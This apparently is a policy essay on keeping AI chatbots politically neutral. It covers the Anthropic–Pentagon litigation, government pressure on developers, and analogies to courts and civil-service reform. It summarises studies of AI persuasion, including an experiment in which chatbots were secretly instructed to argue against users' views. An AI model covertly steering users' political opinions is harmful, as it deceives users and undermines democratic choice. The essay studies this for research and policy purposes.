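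Four weeks later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the second designation under a broader law, which covers the risk that somebody will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Judge Gregory Katsas held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his view that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and Katsas thought that was enough to make the Pentagon's fear reasonable. He also rejected the free-speech claim, because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

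Every developer shapes its models through training, so if Katsas's reading survives, a Democratic defense secretary could demand a contract term that xAI was sure to refuse, then exclude Grok once xAI refused it. She would do best to say nothing about Musk's politics, since Lin found retaliation partly because Trump and Hegseth had attacked Anthropic so openly.

Karen Henderson, the dissenting judge, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Neither the vote nor Anthropic's support was simply partisan. Henderson is a Republican appointee, and FIRE and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed a brief in the San Francisco case with the libertarian Cato Institute and Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology group (FIRE, EFF and others, *Brief of Amici Curiae*, 2026).

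On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018, and Morse thinks it will probably rehear this one (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

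The June action was shorter and perhaps more worrying. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The October 2026 Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argues that the United States now licenses models in practice, though no law provides for this.

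The justification for all this was security, and advanced models do raise serious security questions. But an official who can take a company's best product off the market for 19 days can pressure the company without winning in court. He could phone the company that same week and mention its model's answers about elections, and outsiders might never find out. A Republican who is comfortable with that power today should imagine the next Democratic commerce secretary having it.

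### The new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will control them from 3 January 2027. They will be able to issue subpoenas and hold hearings, but Trump remains president until January 2029 and will keep control of the agencies that buy, license or blacklist models. This is the first real federal power Democrats have gained since Trump returned to office.

Democrats have promised to use their midterm mandate on AI. Markey joked that they would need new forests to print all the subpoenas, and Greg Casar, who leads the House progressives, called the results the "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake", according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Musk had spent nearly half a billion dollars on the elections and got almost nothing for it.

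Democrats' announced targets mostly concern money and conduct. Garcia, who will chair the House Oversight Committee, wants to question Musk about firing federal workers in 2025. Warren, in line to chair the Senate Banking Committee, warned companies that cheat families and investors but named none (AsiaOne, *Democrats plan probes of Musk, Miller, corporate America after midterm rout*, 2026). A tracker in Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) shows a rush of demands about Nvidia in late November, after the chipmaker reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive with "input" from senior officials while Congress was examining its compliance with export controls. Several Republicans also objected.

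Those plans could easily extend to what chatbots say, though that isn't their subject. An inquiry into Musk might turn to Grok's training, and the law firm Covington (2026) expects Democrats to examine any company whose dealings with the Trump administration suggest favouritism. Democrats have already tried this on another technology company, which had told Jordan that Biden's officials pressed it to remove posts about COVID-19. According to Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly*, Raskin called this a "coerced confession" that came within days of a settlement with Trump. The opposition targeted a company for complying with the party in power, which is the second penalty that developers faced in the earlier model.

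Democrats could reply in kind without doing harm. A new chairman could take Jordan's letter of March 2025, replace "Biden-Harris" with "Trump", and send it to the same 16 companies and xAI. The companies' replies would show what officials had asked developers to change. This would make hidden political tilts easier to detect, which is badly needed for a bargain between the parties. But a chairman who told xAI which of Grok's answers to fix would be copying Bailey.

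### Which way the companies moved

Many companies, including Google and Microsoft, at first said nothing about Trump's purchasing order, as MarketBeat noted at the time. Pressure had already changed how social media companies behaved. Roose pointed out that YouTube began allowing more denial of election results in 2023 and that Meta ended its fact-checking programme in 2025, both of which critics saw as surrender to the right.

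Meta took a similar line on AI. When it released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that leading models had historically leaned left. It reported that Llama 4 gave answers with a strong political lean about as often as Grok and half as often as Meta's previous model. In August it settled a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist whom its chatbot had falsely linked to the Capitol riot. It also took him on as an adviser on political bias, without appointing a comparable progressive adviser.

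OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of political bias that October and November, within four months of the order. The timing suggests the companies had Republicans in mind. But the tests penalise slant in either direction, and OpenAI had asked its models to be objective well before Trump signed the order.

It is hard to say whether this was a move towards neutrality or towards the party in power, because a model that leans left under a Republican government would move right in either case. If the company wanted to please the government rather than be neutral, it would keep moving the model right, past the middle.

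By June 2026 most of the models hadn't reached the middle. In the Washington Post's test, nearly a year after the order, GPT-5.5 still leaned left in most of its answers. Gemini, whose maker had suffered the worst embarrassment over a left-wing tilt, was the most balanced. Grok showed the clearest shift past neutral on particular topics, under pressure from its owner. So companies changed what they published about neutrality much more readily than how their models answered.

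Pressure from Washington seems to have worked best where officials could take away a specific product or contract. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business, and OpenAI held back a release when the government asked. Nobody has yet made a comparable threat over a model's answers about abortion or taxes, so nobody knows how many developers would refuse.

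## Will control keep changing hands?

Every selfish reason for restraint discussed so far depends on a party expecting to lose power at some point. That is reasonable to expect in the United States, and the Democrats' midterm victory has just confirmed it for Congress. It is less clear whether politicians who expect to lose restrain themselves, or whether a party could use AI models to avoid losing.

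### Courts as insurance

Independent courts constrain governments and protect their opponents, so it is puzzling that governments tolerate them. Ramseyer (1994), in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts*, argued that politicians favour independent judges when they expect elections to continue and expect to lose some of them. A party that expects to keep winning will prefer judges it can influence.

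Japan is a natural test, because the Liberal Democratic Party has governed it for most of the time since the Second World War. Rasmusen and Ramseyer (1997) studied the careers of 275 Japanese judges in *Judicial Independence in Civil Law Regimes*, partly to see how far politicians had manipulated them. They found strong evidence that the system rewards the ablest and most productive judges. *Predicting Court Outcomes through Political Preferences* (Ramseyer, 2008) describes Japan's Supreme Court justices as about as independent as American ones, but its lower-court judges as dependent. Other scholars of Japan dispute this and point out that judges run the office that decides their colleagues' postings and promotions.

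The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg developed the idea into an "insurance" theory, in which politicians will accept judicial review if their chance of losing power, multiplied by the harm they would suffer from losing it, exceeds the harm the court will do them while they are in office. His book *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) applies this kind of political explanation, rather than the usual cultural one, to constitutional courts in Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia.

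In *Economic Analysis and the Design of Constitutional Courts*, Ginsburg (2002) used data from 18 post-communist countries to test his prediction that a party with a big lead would create a weaker court. He measured the largest party's lead over the second largest in parliament after the first election under the new constitution. For every ten percentage points of lead, the court had about one judge fewer, and he expected smaller courts to judge less accurately. Judges' terms were also shorter and public access narrower where one party dominated, but chance could easily explain both.

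Eighteen countries is a very small sample, and the number of judges is a poor guide to their independence. A court's formal design can also mislead. On paper, Belarus has no dominant party and long judicial terms, but Alexander Lukashenko has been president since 1994.

A much larger study, *Why Do Countries Adopt Constitutional Review?*, covers 204 countries from 1781 to 2011 and also attributes the spread of these courts to domestic electoral politics. But nearly three-quarters of the world's constitutions now provide for constitutional review, and Ginsburg and Versteeg note in *Models of Constitutional Review* that many of these belong to non-democracies. Rulers who face no real elections must have some other motive for adopting it.

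France shows the mechanism more clearly than the statistics do. Charles de Gaulle, confident of his popularity, created a constitutional council that could review laws only before they took effect, and only when certain officials requested it. In 1974 President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, whose party was small, gave parliamentary minorities the right to request reviews too. His allies would need that right once they were out of office. Opposition parties have used it heavily ever since.

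### Giving up patronage in the American states

American state governments are a closer parallel to AI, because they gave up a means of winning elections. Governors once gave state jobs to their supporters, who were expected to campaign for the party and often to pay it part of their salaries. A merit-based civil service ended this, but only nine states had a general civil service law by 1936.

*Elections and Reform* (Ting, Snyder and colleagues, 2013) models a politician in office who cares about her party's next two candidates as well as herself. Patronage jobs help her party at the next election, but if the party loses, the winner takes over the jobs and uses them against it. She therefore keeps patronage while her party looks likely to win and abolishes it when defeat looks likely.

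To test this, Ting and colleagues studied states where one party had dominated the legislature before reform. They measured that party's underlying support by its share of the presidential vote, which state jobs were less likely to affect. That share fell from about 58% to 54% over the twenty years before reform. It also fell in states where the dominant party still held both the legislature and the governorship when it passed the law, so those parties acted before losing control.

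A falling average in states that reformed is weaker evidence than a comparison with states that didn't. Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2020) compared states over time and found that reform was more likely when the parties shared control of the state government. Parties that share control may want to stop a rival from using patronage now, whatever they expect from the next election. *Civil Service Adoption in America* argues that earlier studies ignored government employees, who gained most from reform and had their own reasons to want it.

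Even if the insurance account is right, it only partly supports the reciprocity argument. These parties used patronage for years and gave it up when their rivals were about to inherit it. A party might similarly tilt AI models for a decade and pass a neutrality law in its last months. Ting and colleagues also note that a departing government can use civil service reform to lock its own appointees into their jobs. The equivalent for AI would be a law that declared the existing models neutral and barred the next government from changing them.

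### How well AI persuades

A party in office would have less to fear from elections if it could win them by using models tilted in its favor. That depends partly on how well chatbots change voters' minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The best human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters had paid time to research the issues. Even so, the AI was more persuasive than every group of humans.

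| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

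The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. When the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it only matched the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Accuracy mattered much less. True and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's influence had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A government that relied on such conversations would have to keep them going until election day.

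It would also have to get people into such conversations. Everyone in these experiments had agreed to discuss a set topic, which is rare in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota use it for everyday tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally.

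After eight weeks, support for a payment of $1,500 a month had moved about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which can't be distinguished from zero, though a broader three-question measure showed a very small effect. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for the eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved support by 21 points.

The hidden version failed partly because it had few openings, and a passing remark during a chat about household bills is much weaker than a sustained argument. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to persuade never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features that steered people towards economic topics. But more openings didn't seem to help. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most opportunities received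 more than twice as many persuasive messages as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

Users also rated the altered chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### From opinions to elections

Hidden tilts therefore look less dangerous than many people feared, at least when they are instructions in a system prompt. An open tilt is far more powerful, but it requires a user to take part, and anyone can see it.

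The greater danger may be that models help one side more than the other. Campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even when every campaign has access to the best models, the companies that supply them could decide a contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. If a model wrote much better for one party's campaign than for the other's, most voters would never know, though the disadvantaged campaign probably would. Testing a model with paired requests from opposed sides is meant to reveal this difference.

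Neither experiment measured votes. Nobody has tested what happens when much of a country uses the same politically slanted model for years while opponents respond with their own advertisements and models. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on issues more polarised than basic income, but they warn that a company could train a model to be more persuasive, which they didn't try.

A rough calculation shows how large an effect would have to be to threaten turnover. Suppose two parties are evenly matched, and the margin between them varies by chance from one election to the next, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Suppose also that half of voters use a model the government has tilted, and that one in a hundred of those users switches from the opposition to the government as a result. The margin moves by 1 point, and the government's chance of winning rises from 50% to about 60%. In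 the repeated example, restraint broke down once a party's chance of keeping control passed 8/9. To reach that level, the model would have to win over about one user in twenty.

A ten-point increase in its chance of winning would be a substantial advantage, but the government would still often lose elections. With an effect five times larger, it would rarely lose. Existing evidence suggests that a hidden tilt alone is unlikely to have an effect that large, although a government could combine it with unequal help for campaigns or false information about how to vote.

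### The last round

Cooperation between selfish rivals can unravel if they know which round will be the last, because nobody can punish a betrayal in that round. Likewise, a party that expects never to lose power again can tilt models as it likes without fearing that its rival will retaliate.

If one side stays in power, its opponents need its restraint even more. In the repeated example, the side out of power loses 2 from a tilt each term, and each term counts for 0.9 of the one before. If restraint breaks down permanently and every election has even odds of changing control, the side that starts out of power loses 6.5 in total, because it can expect turns of its own. If it never returns to office, it loses 20.

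After passing civil service laws, state governments behaved much as this reasoning predicts. Arkansas and New Mexico repealed theirs within two years, and Connecticut and Louisiana within eight. Kansas's legislature refused to fund its system, Tennessee's governor exempted many jobs, and Michigan temporarily gutted its law. Ting and colleagues found that all seven states had a dominant party, and that its underlying support was on average nearly ten points higher at the rollback than when the reform passed.

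Courts can fail in the same way. Bolivia's 2009 constitution limited presidents' terms, and in a 2016 referendum voters refused to let President Evo Morales run for a fourth term. In 2017 the constitutional court ruled that he could run anyway, as *How the Bolivian Constitutional Court Helped the Morales Regime* (Verdugo, 2017) recounts. Verdugo (2019) concludes in *The fall of the Constitution's political insurance* that such protection is easier to negotiate than to keep.

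The last-round problem arises if a party believes it is secure, whether or not it is. If leaders think tilted models will keep them in office, they may abandon restraint even if the models turn out to have only a tiny effect on voters.

The moral version of the argument still holds if one side is permanently dominant, because people behind the veil of ignorance don't know which side they are on. In the example, the dominant side gains 10 in total and the other side loses 20, so a person with an even chance of being on either side would expect to lose 5.

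A dominant party may ignore the reciprocity argument, but to bias a model in its favor, it needs engineers to retrain the model, officials to enforce the contracts and judges to uphold them. Some of these people may refuse to take part in something they couldn't justify to the losing side. Refusals by AI researchers matter because these researchers are scarce and can leave.

### Owners don't face elections

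Voters can't remove the owner of an AI company. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the votes at Meta, could keep control of its models for decades. Such an owner resembles a dominant political party, and his selfish reasons for restraint come mainly from governments, customers and the possibility of a sale.

Governments are the most direct threat to owners, since an owner who pleases one administration may face penalties under the next. Customers can leave at any time, but they may put little pressure on owners. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, users of the altered chatbot sent about as many messages as everyone else. But they were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, so the experiment couldn't show how many would have left a commercial product.

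A sale can transfer control as abruptly as an election. Twitter's managers, whom many conservatives distrusted, spent years building rules and tools for removing posts and suspending accounts. Musk took over those rules and tools when he bought the company in October 2022. The next month he restored Trump's account, which Twitter had banned in January 2021. Twitter was a public company and its shareholders agreed to sell, but a founder with a controlling stake can refuse.

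Rival owners also control their models at the same time, whereas political parties take turns in power. If one company tilts its model left, another can respond within weeks by tilting its own right. The threat of such quick retaliation should deter a company from tilting its model, but only if the retaliation would harm that company's interests. An owner who mainly wants conservative customers may be glad to see a competitor move left.

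### Rules that bind the next government too

While parties are unsure of the future, they can create rules that will still work when one of them becomes secure in power. Such rules have to survive a government that dislikes them.

A statute is harder to remove than an executive order, but it is weakest when one party controls the presidency and both houses of Congress, which is when the opposition most needs it. A hostile government may not need to repeal the statute, because Congress could follow Kansas's example and leave a testing office unfunded, or an agency could follow Tennessee's and exempt the most important chatbots.

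The next two years may be a good time to pass a neutrality law for AI. Ash and colleagues found that divided government favoured civil service reform, and from January a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. However, their strongest results came from states where each party held one legislative chamber, and Democrats will hold both houses. A law would also last longer if some group benefited from defending it. Civil servants and their unions protected merit systems because their jobs depended on them. A neutrality law has no such group yet, though vendors that had built products around a stable rule might object to losing it.

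Independent testers can warn the public without waiting for a government to act. Velez and colleagues observe that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot tells its users, so outsiders can look for it by repeating the same questions over time. A president can't dismiss a university's researchers, but an administration can cut their grants, and a developer can cut off their access. Testers may also miss a bias that appears only for particular users, and they can't stop a dominant party that doesn't mind being exposed.

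Publishing a model's specification with a log of every change makes it harder for a new owner or government to alter the rules quietly. It doesn't prevent anyone from altering them openly. For example, xAI was already publishing Grok's prompts when it told the chatbot to assume that the media were biased. A new owner can also stop publishing, and the published text may differ from what the company trains the model to do.

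Bipartisan boards give the opposition a vote as well as information. Ginsburg compares ways of appointing constitutional judges, and the problems with them would also affect a board overseeing AI. If the president chooses every member, the board gives the opposition no protection. If two institutions must agree on each member, they may leave seats empty. If each institution picks its own members, those members may act as its agents and split along party lines.

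An evenly divided board can deadlock, as the Federal Election Commission often has. The commission has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to act. Members have often split three to three, and at times there have been too few members for the commission to act at all. Presidents may also try to remove members they dislike. In 2025 Trump dismissed Democratic members of several federal commissions before their terms had ended, so legal protection for a board's members depends on whether courts are willing to enforce it.

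Germany has had more success with its constitutional court. Electing a judge requires a two-thirds majority, which no party could reach alone, so the main parties shared out the seats by what Ginsburg describes as a norm of reciprocity. He warned that this arrangement depended on a stable party system. As the far right grew, other parties feared it might one day block appointments or change the court by a simple majority. In December 2024 they wrote the court's size and the judges' terms into the constitution, and allowed one house of parliament to fill a seat if the other was deadlocked.

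An AI board would need a similar rule for tied votes. If a tie lets a change to a federal chatbot's political instructions go ahead, the party in office can tilt the chatbot in its favor whenever its members vote together. If a tie leaves the old instructions in force, that party needs at least one vote from the other side.
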